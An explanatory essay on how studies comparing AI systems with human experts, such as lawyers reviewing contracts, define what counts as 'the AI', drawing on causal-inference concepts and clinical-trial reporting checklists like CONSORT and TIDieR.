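# Defining the Intervention When Comparing AI Systems with Human Experts

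## Where human work enters a comparison between AI and experts

Researchers, companies and governments compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with human experts to learn what the systems can do and how far to rely on them. In a typical study, an AI system and a group of doctors, lawyers or programmers do the same tasks, and graders score the results. The difference in scores usually reaches the public as a short claim, such as "AI outperforms lawyers", which leaves out the work people did on both sides of the comparison. People wrote the AI system's instructions, built the software that fed it documents and decided which of its answers to submit. They also taught the lawyers and told them what to look for. Changing this work can change the result even when the AI model stays the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle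 games with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another.

Medical researchers call the treatment under test the intervention. A pill is fairly easy to describe, but with an AI system, researchers have to decide how much of the surrounding human work counts as part of the treatment, and readers have to find out what the researchers decided.

In contract review, for example, a company checks a supply contract against a list of terms it insists on, such as a cap on its liability or sixty days to pay. Lawyers call this list a playbook. For each item, the reviewer states whether the contract meets the requirement and points to the clause that settles the question. Junior lawyers and outsourcing firms do a lot of this work.

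### Three comparisons

An *arm* of a study is one of the conditions it compares, including everything the members of that arm receive. In the contract example, the AI system can produce the review alone, experts can produce it without the system, or experts can produce it with access to the system. Pairing these arms gives three comparisons, and people often quote a result from one as if it came from another.

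A company can find out whether an AI system's review could replace a lawyer's by comparing the AI alone with experts. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on ten real procurement contracts in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*. They worked for Onit, a legal software company with an interest in the result, and the models they tested are long out of date, but they described their preparations more fully than most. Senior lawyers set the answer key by majority view. The best model and the outsourced reviewers each scored 0.87, and junior lawyers scored 0.86, on a measure that falls with both missed problems and false reports.

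A company that plans to keep its lawyers needs to know what they gain from having the system. Researchers measure this by comparing experts with AI to experts without it, and they call the gain or loss *uplift*. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned sixty law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. On the contract-drafting task, access to GPT-4 raised the grade by 0.24 on a four-point scale and cut the time by 32.1%. These figures don't measure how good a contract GPT-4 would have drafted on its own.

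The remaining comparison, AI alone against experts with AI, shows whether the lawyer improves on the system's review or makes it worse. Few studies allow this comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 of a standard deviation. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI working alone, and in those cases the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by an average of 0.35 of a standard deviation. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and many participants were not experts, so the averages predict little about any particular law office. They do show that AI can help people even when people with AI do no better than the AI alone.

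### What "the AI" consists of

The *model* is the trained network, apart from everything around it. When given the text of a contract, it returns more text. The output depends on the *prompt*, the instructions and material that come with the request. Martin and colleagues prompted one version of GPT-4 to act as an experienced lawyer for the supplier. They gave it the client's checklist and background on both parties, and required a separate entry for every checklist item, with the relevant clause, an explanation and a verdict of met or not met. They also reminded it to reread the contract.

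The *scaffold*, or *harness*, surrounds the model and prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes it as the software that controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how its working material is managed. For legal work, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024) lists tool use, retrieval of passages from legal sources, specialised datasets, prompts hidden from the user and a purpose-built interface. A contract-review scaffold might open the file, look up a statute the contract cites and ask the model again if it skipped an item.

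*Elicitation* is effort spent on getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, an engineer might try ten prompts on old contracts and keep the one that helps the model find the most problems, build a better scaffold, or train the model further on contracts.

The effects of these layers are hard to separate after a study is done. Barry and colleagues registered a trial in which law students worked with no AI, with OpenAI's model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research product. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that both tools improved the quality of the students' work. The students with o1-preview turned in some invented material, whereas those with Vincent turned in about as much as students without AI. Vincent differed from o1-preview in both its scaffold, which retrieves from legal sources, and its underlying model, GPT-4o, so comparing the two products can't show how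 much either contributed to the result.

The *comparator* is the arm against which researchers measure the effect of another arm. A lawyer "without AI" still has a word processor, a search function and old contracts to copy from. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen people who run uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured gain is relative to autocomplete. If a firm adopts the AI system and sends its lawyers on a prompting course in the same week, the course is a *co-intervention*, something given alongside the intervention of interest that could itself change the outcome.

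Uplift in this sense always concerns people's performance and always needs a stated comparator. Others use the term more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful uses by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which does not involve human performance.

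### When the human work enters

The simplest way to find the human work in an arm is to go through the study in chronological order. The table does this for the contract review. Its last row applies wherever people use a tool.

| When the work enters | AI system as reviewer | Lawyer as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Choosing the model, testing prompts, building the scaffold, selecting contracts and turning the playbook into a checklist | Law school, years of practice, the playbook, a briefing about the client |
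| During the run | A hint that a clause deserves a second look, a restart, a correction of a misread date | A question to a colleague, a clarification from the client |
| After the run | Picking one of several reviews, deleting an invented clause, deciding what a vague answer meant | A partner's edits, a second reader |
| On the user's side | Training in how to prompt, technical support | Training on a legal database, a librarian's help |

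Most of the work in Martin and colleagues' study came before the models were run. They tested how well models from five developers reasoned on sample contracts. They excluded any model that could not take in at least 16,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, because shorter limits forced them to cut contracts into pieces and repeat the background with every piece. They also left out non-disclosure agreements as too short to be a serious test. They wrote prompts to suit each model, and setting up and checking these prompts took 16 hours on average.

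Choosing and formatting the task is a form of help that readers seldom recognize. A checklist turns "review this contract" into a series of yes-or-no questions, and whoever wrote it has already done part of a lawyer's job by deciding what matters to the client. If the AI system and the junior lawyer both get the checklist, it gives neither an advantage, but the study then tests only how well they apply the list, not whether they could have written it.

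Human work during the run can affect the result, even though it tends to look minor. If an engineer watching the system tells it to look again at clause 14, the finished review depends on a person who knew that clause was a problem, and in ordinary use there may be no such person. Restarting the system after a software crash is harmless, but restarting it because the review looked poor adds a human judgement about quality to the system's arm of the comparison.

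After the system has run, someone may choose among its outputs. Running it five times and submitting the best review requires someone who can recognise the best one, which is much of what the client pays a lawyer for. Authors and journalists can also choose among whole systems after seeing the scores. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on thirteen AI tools and a group of lawyers, compared on thirty contract-drafting tasks. The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, the best lawyer 70% and the best tool 73.3%. The gap between the best tool and the best lawyer is one contract out of thirty. This comparison uses that tool because it scored highest of the thirteen, and a firm choosing a tool before seeing the scores could not count on picking it.

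Human interpretation also enters through the answer key, where it can affect both arms at once. Martin and colleagues used the majority view of senior lawyers as their answer key, but those lawyers agreed with one another less than the junior lawyers did (0.72 against 0.77 on a standard measure of consistency). Some answers scored as errors may therefore reflect reasonable differences of opinion.

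Training is the main input on the user's side. Before any of the tasks, Choi and colleagues gave their participants several hours of instruction in GPT-4, modelled on training materials for practising attorneys. Participants had this training whether or not they could use GPT-4 for a given task, so the difference between the arms measures the effect of access on trained users, not the effect of the training itself. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift among complete novices, because they would not know how to use the tool, and more among the same people after six months of learning.

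### The expert arm has inputs of its own

Experts also rely on other people's work. The right-hand column of the table includes this work so that readers don't take human contributions to an AI system as evidence of cheating. A lawyer, for example, has a degree and draws on years of other people's corrections and a playbook that somebody else wrote. Nobody subtracts these from the lawyer's score, and it would make little sense to try.

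Martin and colleagues report that the model that was best at spotting problems took 4.7 minutes per contract and a junior lawyer took 56, but neither figure includes preparation. Sixteen hours of prompt work would add 96 minutes per contract if spread over ten contracts, making the model much slower than the lawyer, but only about one minute if spread over a thousand. Martin and colleagues also say that instructing the human reviewers took about as long as setting up the prompts, so a comparison that counts preparation for the model should also count it for the lawyers. Their cost comparison, a few cents against 74 dollars in some cases, also leaves out preparation on the AI side, where it counts only what the model's supplier charged for processing text.

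Experts can also be tested without resources they would normally have. A lawyer who isn't allowed to phone a colleague or search a database during the test is not working as they would for a client, so an AI system that beats that lawyer has achieved less than the score suggests.

### Present, undisclosed, or missing in real use

Every arm contains some human work, which is a problem only when the description of the arm omits it. Such *hidden human input* leads readers to credit the model with what an engineer did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts prompt engineering and preprocessing decisions among the hidden degrees of freedom in such trials, meaning choices that researchers can make in several ways and readers cannot see. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that the documents developers publish with a new model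 often don't make clear whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task. An input can also be public in one place and missing in another. ARC Prize published both of the scores quoted at the start, with the software behind each, but its general results table gives one score per model and doesn't list the harness.

Disclosing an input does not establish whether it would exist in real use. Suppose a vendor's engineer rewrites the prompt for every contract in a trial, and the report includes this fact. A customer who buys the product without the engineer should still expect worse reviews. Now suppose the vendor keeps its prompt secret but ships it with the product. Readers of the trial may give the model too much credit, but the score is still a fair guide to what the customer will get. Martin and colleagues' prompts fall between these cases. They printed examples, and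 a firm could get the same benefit by spending a similar number of hours on its own prompts.

### Which inputs belong to the thing under test

Custom has largely answered this for the lawyer. Schooling counts as part of the lawyer because it stays with them from job to job, while a colleague's secret help in an exam does not count. No such custom exists yet for AI systems, and the people who might set one have different interests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, and that those comparing models should rely on the settings developers use in their products. ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain harness, the same for every developer, so that differences in score would reflect the models. Both positions are reasonable. A developer gains from settings that favor its model, but a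 plain harness is also a human design, and it can hold back a model trained to work differently. ARC Prize now intends to report results both ways.

The correct boundary depends on what somebody wants to do with the result, so no general rule seems likely to identify it. A firm deciding whether to buy a contract-review tool should count the vendor's prompt, which comes with the tool, but not the engineer who corrected the tool during the trial. Someone who wants to know how much the bare model understands about contracts might leave out both. A safety official worried about what a determined user could get from the model would want to include the engineer. All three can use the same study if the researchers recorded the prompt and the corrections separately. If the researchers reported only that "the AI" reviewed the contracts, they have chosen one boundary for every reader, probably without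 saying where it lies.

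## What a difference between two arms measures

Suppose a study reports that an AI system scored five points below a group of lawyers on the same contracts. Most readers would infer that a client who had sent those contracts to the AI would have got slightly worse reviews. Statisticians and epidemiologists have worked out when a difference between two groups supports such an inference. They were thinking of drugs and operations, but their answer applies to AI systems with little change, and much of it concerns how precisely researchers have to say what each group received.

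### Potential outcomes and consistency

In their framework, every patient in a study has a *potential outcome* for each treatment the patient might receive. Y(a) is the outcome under treatment *a*, and the effect of a heart transplant on a patient is the difference between Y(transplant) and Y(medication). Doctors see only one of these outcomes, because the patient either has the transplant or doesn't. Randomised trials get around this by assigning treatments at random, so that each group's average outcome can estimate the average everyone would have had under that group's treatment.

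When researchers compare an AI system with lawyers, the unit can be a contract. Y(AI) is the score the AI's review of the contract would get, and Y(lawyer) is the score a lawyer's review would get. Researchers can observe both by giving the same contract to the AI and to a lawyer. When they compare lawyers with and without AI, they can't observe both scores for the same lawyer and contract, because the lawyer's first review would influence the second. Comparing an AI system with lawyers still requires Y(AI) to be one definite number, which depends on what the researchers mean by "AI".

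The *consistency* assumption, which links potential outcomes to data, is that the observed outcome of a patient who received treatment *a* is Y(a). Hernán and Robins (2024) show in their textbook *Causal Inference* that this requires researchers to specify the treatment in enough detail for its outcome to be definite, and to count as treated only patients who received it as specified. A transplant trial's protocol therefore sets out the anaesthesia, surgical technique, aftercare and anti-rejection drugs. Otherwise, each doctor might perform a different operation under the same name.

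"Gaining 20 kilograms" is not a sufficiently detailed treatment. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus gains the weight by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same weight by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. His outcome depends on how he gains the weight, so Y(weight gain) has no definite value. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) makes this argument against the literature on obesity and mortality. The studies did not specify how people would reach a given body mass index, and different ways of reaching the same index may have different effects on mortality. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) rejects the argument and illustrates its consequence with made-up figures. If the argument were right, researchers could no longer say that obesity causes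 100,000 deaths a year. They would have to say that, among obese people, exercise could prevent 100,000 deaths, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000 and liposuction none.

Hernán and Robins, by contrast, consider taking a weight-loss pill well defined, because nobody has to decide anything about diet or exercise before giving someone the pill. "The AI reviewed the contract" is in this respect closer to "Zeus gained 20 kilograms" than to taking a pill. Nobody can give a contract to a named AI model without also choosing a prompt, a number of attempts and a rule for deciding which answer counts, and these choices have their own effects on the review.

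Researchers can also define a treatment well but fail to deliver it. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, the treatment is a transplant by a surgeon who has done at least ten in the last five years, but every surgeon in the data has done between five and nine, so nobody received that treatment. The same problem arises if the vendor whose engineer rewrote the prompt for every contract sells the product without the engineer.

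### Several versions of one treatment

Researchers could treat each surgeon, or each prompt, as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, explain why this isn't always possible or desirable. The data may not record who operated. A patient who is deciding whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average outcome across surgeons, and a health service can't send everyone to the best surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernan therefore use notation that separates the treatment from its version. Y(surgery, 1), Y(surgery, 2) and Y(surgery, 3) are a patient's outcomes under surgery by each of three surgeons. If all three are equal for every patient, the version is irrelevant and the outcome can be written as Y(surgery). If they differ, the result for the surgery arm depends on who operated on whom.

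In the simplest case, an arm's mean is the average of the means its versions would produce, with each version weighted by how often researchers delivered it:

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here M is the mean of the arm, mₖ is the mean that version k would have produced if every patient or task in the arm had received it, and wₖ is the share of patients or tasks that did receive it. The weights wₖ add up to one.

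The formula requires that, within the arm, the version a patient gets be unrelated to how that patient would fare under any of the versions. Assigning versions at random guarantees this. If doctors choose versions based on the patient's condition, researchers can still apply the formula separately among patients in similar condition and then average over these groups, provided they have measured everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

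Hernán and Robins show how badly a comparison can go when the protocol leaves part of the intervention unspecified. They imagine two randomised trials of an operation, with identical populations and identical protocols that don't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, high-risk patients go to experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are assigned to surgeons regardless of risk, and many high-risk patients die after being operated on by inexperienced surgeons. Both trials randomised properly, but they delivered different treatments, and nobody could have discovered this from the protocols.

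Researchers who only want to compare whole arms don't need to know which version of a treatment each patient received, such as which surgeon operated. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that if patients are randomly assigned to surgery or radiation, the difference in average outcomes is a causal effect even when nobody recorded the versions. It is the effect of surgery given how the hospitals in the study assigned surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment together with its version a "regime", and a treatment together with an unknown rule for assigning versions a "policy". A trial without data on versions measures the effect of a policy, and its result applies elsewhere only to the extent that others assign versions in a similar way.

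### "The AI" as a family of versions

A few choices can produce many versions of an AI arm. Suppose researchers can use either of two prompts and either of two scaffolds, and can have the system answer once or five times. If it answers five times, they can pick the answer to submit at random, or have software or an expert pick it. These options give sixteen versions, and a newspaper would report all of them under the same model name.

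In many tests the engineers settle on one version and use it for every task, so that version has a weight of one and the score measures it alone. Mixtures arise when engineers change the prompt halfway through or step in on only some tasks. The model's supplier can also change the model during a study, which Paskov and colleagues list as a case of an ill-defined treatment. Mixtures are hardest to avoid when people use the AI, since each person writes different prompts. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the similar example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who continue for months and mothers who soon stop, with or without supplements. Access to AI likewise covers a lawyer who checks every clause with a chatbot and a lawyer who tries it once. For such reasons, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*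 recommends reading a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", and it faults existing trial guidelines for assuming that treatments stay the same.

The expert arm also has several versions, unlike the control arm in some medical comparisons. Donor livers differ in quality, so a liver transplant has several versions, but *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* treats going without a transplant as having only one. For lawyers without AI, the version depends on the time and resources the study allows them. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a treatment can beat the control on average even though a version of the control that hospitals seldom use would beat every version of the treatment. Likewise, an AI system could outscore lawyers who have only the resources a study gave them, but lose to lawyers who also have a database.

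### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A test has 100 questions about contracts, and experts answer 65% of them correctly. Four systems built on the same AI model also take the test. Each uses either a generic prompt or one that is part of a scaffold an expert built, and gives either one answer to each question or five from which an expert picks. For now, the example ignores chance variation in the scores.

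| Version of the AI arm | Score | Difference from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, one answer | 40% | −25 points |
| Generic prompt, expert picks from five | 50% | −15 points |
| Expert-built scaffold, one answer | 60% | −5 points |
| Expert-built scaffold, expert picks from five | 80% | +15 points |

The claims "experts outperform the AI" and "the AI outperforms experts" are both accurate for this test, depending on which row of results they describe. The only version that beats the experts includes an expert who reads five answers to every question, so it could fairly be called a person working with AI.

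The value of the scaffold also depends on how the answer is chosen. It adds 20 points when the system gives one answer and 30 when an expert picks from five. The expert's picking adds 10 points with the generic prompt and 20 with the scaffold. Going from the first row to the last adds 40 points, of which the scaffold alone accounts for 20 and the picking alone for 10. The remaining 10 appear only when both are present, which statisticians call an *interaction*. This could happen if the five answers from the generic prompt all contain the same mistake, so the expert has nothing better to pick, while the scaffold produces more varied answers.

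The extra 10 points appear only when the scaffold and the expert's picking are combined, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Splitting them equally would credit the scaffold with 25 points and the picking with 15, but no measurement supports that split over any other. The size of the interaction also depends on whether the two effects are expected to add or multiply. The scaffold alone multiplies the generic score by 1.5 and the picking alone multiplies it by 1.25. If the effects are expected to multiply, the two together should score 75%, which leaves only 5 extra points.

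The weights matter if the company uses a mixture of versions. Suppose it uses the strongest version on some questions, chosen at random, and the weakest on the rest. By the formula, the AI arm beats the experts only if the strongest version answers more than 62.5% of the questions. If a report omits this share, readers can't see what determined the result.

The assumption behind the formula matters just as much. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and consider only the versions that give one answer. The generic prompt gets 70% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, while the scaffold gets 70% and 50%. These figures average to the 40% and 60% in the table. If chance gives each version half the questions, the arm scores 50%, as the formula predicts. If engineers use the scaffold only for the hard questions, the arm scores 60%, and if they use it only for the easy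 ones, 40%. The weights are one half in all three cases. When the scaffold is used only for the hard questions, it scores 50% on them and the generic prompt scores 70% on the easy ones. A reader who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the scaffold does harm.

### Choosing a version on purpose

None of the four rows is the AI's true score, so researchers have to decide which one they want to know about. Medical regulators use the term *estimand* for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including which treatments it compares. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises the rules for testing medicines, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number. Under the guideline, trial planners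 must define the estimand first and design the trial around it. In the invented test, researchers who run all four versions and then decide that they meant the last row are choosing the estimand after the test instead of before it.

ICH pays particular attention to what happens after treatment begins, such as a patient taking an additional medicine. Under what it calls the treatment-policy strategy, researchers use the patient's outcome regardless, and the additional medicine becomes part of the treatment they are comparing. Under a hypothetical strategy, they try to estimate the outcome the patient would have had without it. Both strategies are legitimate, but they measure different things. The same choice arises when an engineer restarts a stalled AI system. Suppose this happened on ten of the hundred questions in the run that scored 60%, and the system got seven of those ten right. The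 treatment-policy score is 60%. The score without the engineer is between 53% and 63%, because the system got 53 of the other ninety questions right and could have got anywhere from none to all of the ten right without a restart. To narrow the range, researchers need an assumption or another run without the engineer.

People who run AI uplift studies also mix up estimands for today with estimands for years from now. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that a study may measure how well people can use an AI for a task today, when those responsible for safety want to know how well people would do after several more years of practice with it.

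The choice of version depends on the study's purpose. Trialists have long divided purposes into two groups, which the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch called *explanatory* and *pragmatic* in 1967. Their example was a drug that patients take for a period before radiotherapy to make their tumours more sensitive to radiation. Researchers with an explanatory aim want to know whether the drug has any effect, so they make the comparison group wait just as long for radiotherapy, leaving the drug as the only difference. Researchers with a pragmatic aim want to know which treatment doctors should give, so they start the comparison group's radiotherapy at once, as doctors would if they weren't giving the drug. The two trials can reach opposite conclusions even though their comparison groups get the same radiation.

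A study of AI systems with an explanatory aim keeps conditions as equal and minimal as it can. Researchers might run several models in the same simple harness, as ARC Prize did, or give the lawyer and the AI the same checklist and nothing else. In a study with a pragmatic aim, each arm gets what it would have in use. Such a study may deliberately leave some details open so that the mix of versions in the study resembles the mix outside it, as Hernán and Robins note of medical trials. In the invented test, the relevant figure is 40% for a law firm that will type its questions into a chat window and 60% for a firm that buys the scaffold. If the second firm also plans to have a lawyer read five answers to every question, the relevant figure is 80%, and the cost should include the lawyer's hours. Researchers make a mistake when they choose a version for one aim and state the conclusion for the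 other.

### Designs that separate the contributions

To learn what each input contributed, researchers have to vary the inputs. The most complete way is a *factorial* design, which runs every combination. The table above comes from a factorial design with two inputs, and no smaller set of arms would have revealed the interaction. In a larger example, the Exgentic evaluation, Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures and five models across six sets of tasks. According to the summary in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation among the commercial models than the choice of architecture, but architecture still made a difference for a given model.

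The number of arms grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with two settings each need 32 arms. Researchers can run a selected fraction of these, but only by assuming that some of the interactions are zero. Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because an estimate of one combines the errors of four arms. If each arm in the invented test had its own 100 questions, the 10-point interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points, too large to distinguish it from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, each arm would need about 700 questions. Researchers can reduce the error by giving a model the same questions in every arm and clearing its memory each time, so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison. Medicine can seldom do the equivalent with patients, because one treatment can affect how a patient responds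 to the next. Hernán and Robins consider it implausible, for most treatments they study, that nothing carries over. The expert who picks the answers also remembers earlier questions, so each new arm needs either new questions or a different expert. A factorial design also covers only the inputs that researchers thought to vary. If one engineer wrote both prompts, the design can't show how much the results depend on that engineer's skill.

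Adding or removing one component takes only two arms. Rodionov changed one instruction in a coding agent's prompt to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice about the task. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, this raised the mean score by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The agent still did worse than one with a scaffold designed for these games, so Rodionov had the script, instead of the model, restart the game whenever it was over. The model's instructions already included the rule for restarting, but having the script carry it out closed about 34% to 60% of the gap. This is good evidence that a scaffold can help without supplying new facts about the task.

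The difference is weaker evidence about why the scores rose. An agent that stops, reports and resumes may also work for longer, and the higher scores did come with higher computing costs. Rodionov states that the experiments can't separate the effect of better procedures from that of more computation. To do that, researchers would need another arm that uses the same amount of computation without the new instruction. The effect of changing one component also depends on the rest of the system. In the invented test, adding the scaffold to the bare system gains 20 points, while removing it from the full system loses 30. Researchers who report either number as "the contribution of the scaffold" have to say what else was in place.

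When someone chooses among a system's outputs, an additional arm can isolate the effect of that choice. If the system produces five answers to each question, researchers can score the same five in several ways. Picking one at random gives, on average, the score for a single answer. Letting software pick shows what the product could do unattended. Having an expert pick adds human judgement. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five is the highest score any picker could reach. Brown and colleagues, cited by Rodionov, found that this share rises as a model makes more attempts. In the expert arm, the expert has to read 500 answers for 100 questions, and the result doesn't show whether they recognised the right answer or already knew it. Researchers can check by having the same expert answer comparable questions without the AI.

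Equal preparation addresses a different problem, in which one arm had weeks of attention and the other had an email with instructions. Researchers give each arm the same time budget, such as the sixteen hours that Martin and colleagues spent on their prompts. Competing AI systems can also get equal budgets, so that a favoured system doesn't win because its engineers put in more effort. An hour is a crude unit, though, because an hour from an excellent prompt writer may achieve as much as a week from a poor one, and an hour's briefing does little for a lawyer who already knows the client. The result also applies only to the budget tested. A system that trails after two hours of preparation may lead after two hundred, and a study at a single budget can't show at what budget the ranking changes.

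The remaining design tests a frozen scaffold on tasks its builders have never seen. Engineers who tune a scaffold while watching its scores on a test will end up with some rules that suit only that test, often without noticing. A frozen scaffold can't adapt, so any advantage it keeps on new tasks is more likely to be general. Rodionov ran the same two agents, without changing their code or prompts, on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a set of labyrinths and practical command-line jobs. The instruction to stop and report raised the labyrinth scores in seven of eight comparisons but made little consistent difference on the command-line jobs, where the puzzle game results alone would have suggested a larger effect.

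The new tasks are the expensive part, because they stop being new once the engineers have seen the results. Freezing the scaffold doesn't remove the human work from the score, since the scaffold still contains the engineers' ideas, and the test measures how well those ideas work on new tasks. It doesn't measure what the same engineers could achieve if they had a week to work on the new tasks, which a buyer who can hire them would want to know.

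### Which versions need specifying

Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that this demand for detail never ends. If "obesity" is too vague, so is "one hour of strenuous exercise a day", since running and boxing may not have the same effect on mortality. Running divides into sprinting and longer distances, and sprinting divides into 100 metres and 200 metres. By this standard, nobody could ask a causal question without first answering an infinite series of others. They add that the details sometimes don't matter. Drugs that lower blood pressure work in quite different ways, but patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

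The same objection applies to AI systems. A critic can always find something missing from a report, because no report could list the server that handled each request, the time of day and every comma in the prompt. Hernán and Robins say that absolute precision is neither necessary nor possible. A study needs to specify only the versions that change the outcome. A study of exercise doesn't have to record whether people ran around the park clockwise or anticlockwise, because experts agree that it makes no difference to health. A study of transplants should specify the surgeon's experience, because it affects survival.

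Lundberg's lecture slides, *Versions of Treatment* (2019), use an example from Hernán. The question "does drinking water kill?" is too vague to answer. The slides make it more precise by specifying, in turn, fresh water, a swig from the Broad Street pump in London, the days of the 1854 cholera outbreak, a comparison with people who drank only from other pumps, and whether the sick received rehydration treatment. The question needs these details because each would change the number of deaths, but it does not need the colour of the cup, which would have no effect.

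Somebody has to judge what matters, and that judgement can be wrong. Hernán and Robins consider a treatment well enough defined when experts agree that it is, and they admit that later research may overturn that agreement. The judgement also depends on the outcome, since, as VanderWeele and Hernán point out, versions of a treatment can be equivalent for one outcome and differ for another. For example, the tone of an AI's review may not affect how many problems the AI finds, but it may strongly affect whether a client believes the review.

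With AI systems, researchers can often change a detail and run the system again to test whether it matters, instead of relying on judgement. Such tests are harder to do in medicine, but AI research needs them more, because intuition about which details matter is less reliable for AI systems than for surgery. Few people would have guessed that one instruction about when to stop could change the score by seven points on one set of tasks and barely change it on another.

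Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, raises a deeper objection in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He holds that a state can have an effect of its own, regardless of how anyone brings it about. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, yet the pressure has a definite effect on how bumpy the ride is. By analogy, someone might argue that a model has a definite ability to review contracts, whatever prompt draws it out, and that comparisons with experts should measure this ability.

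The analogy holds only in part. Physicists can define pressure independently of how it is changed, as the rate at which gas molecules transfer momentum to a wall. Nobody has a comparable definition of a model's ability to review contracts, and every measurement of that ability depends on the prompt used. Pearl's approach suggests how to get closer to one. Researchers can learn about the effect of smoking from experiments that vary only cigarette advertising, if they understand how advertising affects smoking. Similarly, they can learn about a model by testing it with many prompts and scaffolds. If it fails under every competent attempt to help it, the model itself is probably the cause. If it scores 40% with one prompt and 60% with a scaffold, they have learned that it can reach at least 60% with that much help, but they don't yet know how much higher someone else could get it to score.

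## How clinical trial guidance handles complex interventions

Drug companies can put the same dose of the same compound into every tablet, but surgeons can't standardise an operation in this way because the treatment includes their own skill, the work of the anaesthetist and ward nurses, and the exercises afterwards. Psychotherapy depends just as much on who provides it. Researchers who tested such treatments had to decide what counted as part of them long before anyone compared an AI model with a lawyer, and they have written detailed guidance on how to do so.

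The main guideline for reporting randomised trials is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which dates from 1996. Its current handbook, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, cites a review of 135 trials, of which 71% found better outcomes in hospitals that treated more patients and 70% found better outcomes with more active care providers. Busy hospitals may also attract different patients, so practice may not fully explain the association. Trial planners still take experience seriously. In one trial of treatments for burst brain aneurysms, only specialists who had done at least 30 procedures from inside the blood vessel could treat aneurysms that way.

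In a trial of a health website, staff may teach patients to use the site, answer their questions and phone those who stop logging in. Any of this can change the outcome, even though the website, like a pill, can be the same for every patient.

### The twelve items of TIDieR

For a long time, readers of published trials often couldn't find out what the treatment had been. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 137 non-drug interventions, which found that only 39% were adequately described in the paper, its appendices, its references or a website. Writing to the trials' authors raised the figure to 59%. Drug trials described their treatments better, but still often left out details. Only 11% of 262 chemotherapy trials gave complete details of the treatment, and 16% didn't report the route by which the drug was given.

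Hoffmann and colleagues responded with a checklist called TIDieR, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication. They started with 34 possible items, surveyed about 90 experts and settled on 12 items after a two-day meeting in Oxford. The right-hand column below adapts the items to an AI system that reviews contracts.

| TIDieR item | What researchers describe | In contract review by AI |
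|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief name | A name or phrase that identifies the treatment | The product, and whether a person checks its reviews |
| 2. Why | The reasoning behind the essential elements | Why the prompt demands a clause for every verdict |
| 3. What (materials) | Everything used to deliver the treatment or train its providers, and where to get it | Prompts, playbook, training slides |
| 4. What (procedures) | The steps, including supporting activities | Everything from opening the file to submitting the review |
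| 5. Who provided | Providers' expertise, background and training | Who wrote the prompts and who watched the runs |
| 6. How | Face to face or remote, one at a time or in groups | Chat window or automated system, single contracts or batches |
| 7. Where | The location and the infrastructure it needs | The firm's computers or the vendor's |
| 8. When and how much | Number, timing, length and intensity of sessions | Attempts per contract, time limit, computing budget |
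| 9. Tailoring | Planned adaptation to individuals, with its rules | Rules for changing the prompt by type of contract |
| 10. Modifications | Changes to the treatment during the study | A new prompt or model halfway through |
| 11. How well (planned) | How researchers checked and maintained delivery | A plan to search the logs for unplanned help |
| 12. How well (actual) | How closely delivery matched the plan | The share of contracts reviewed without such help |

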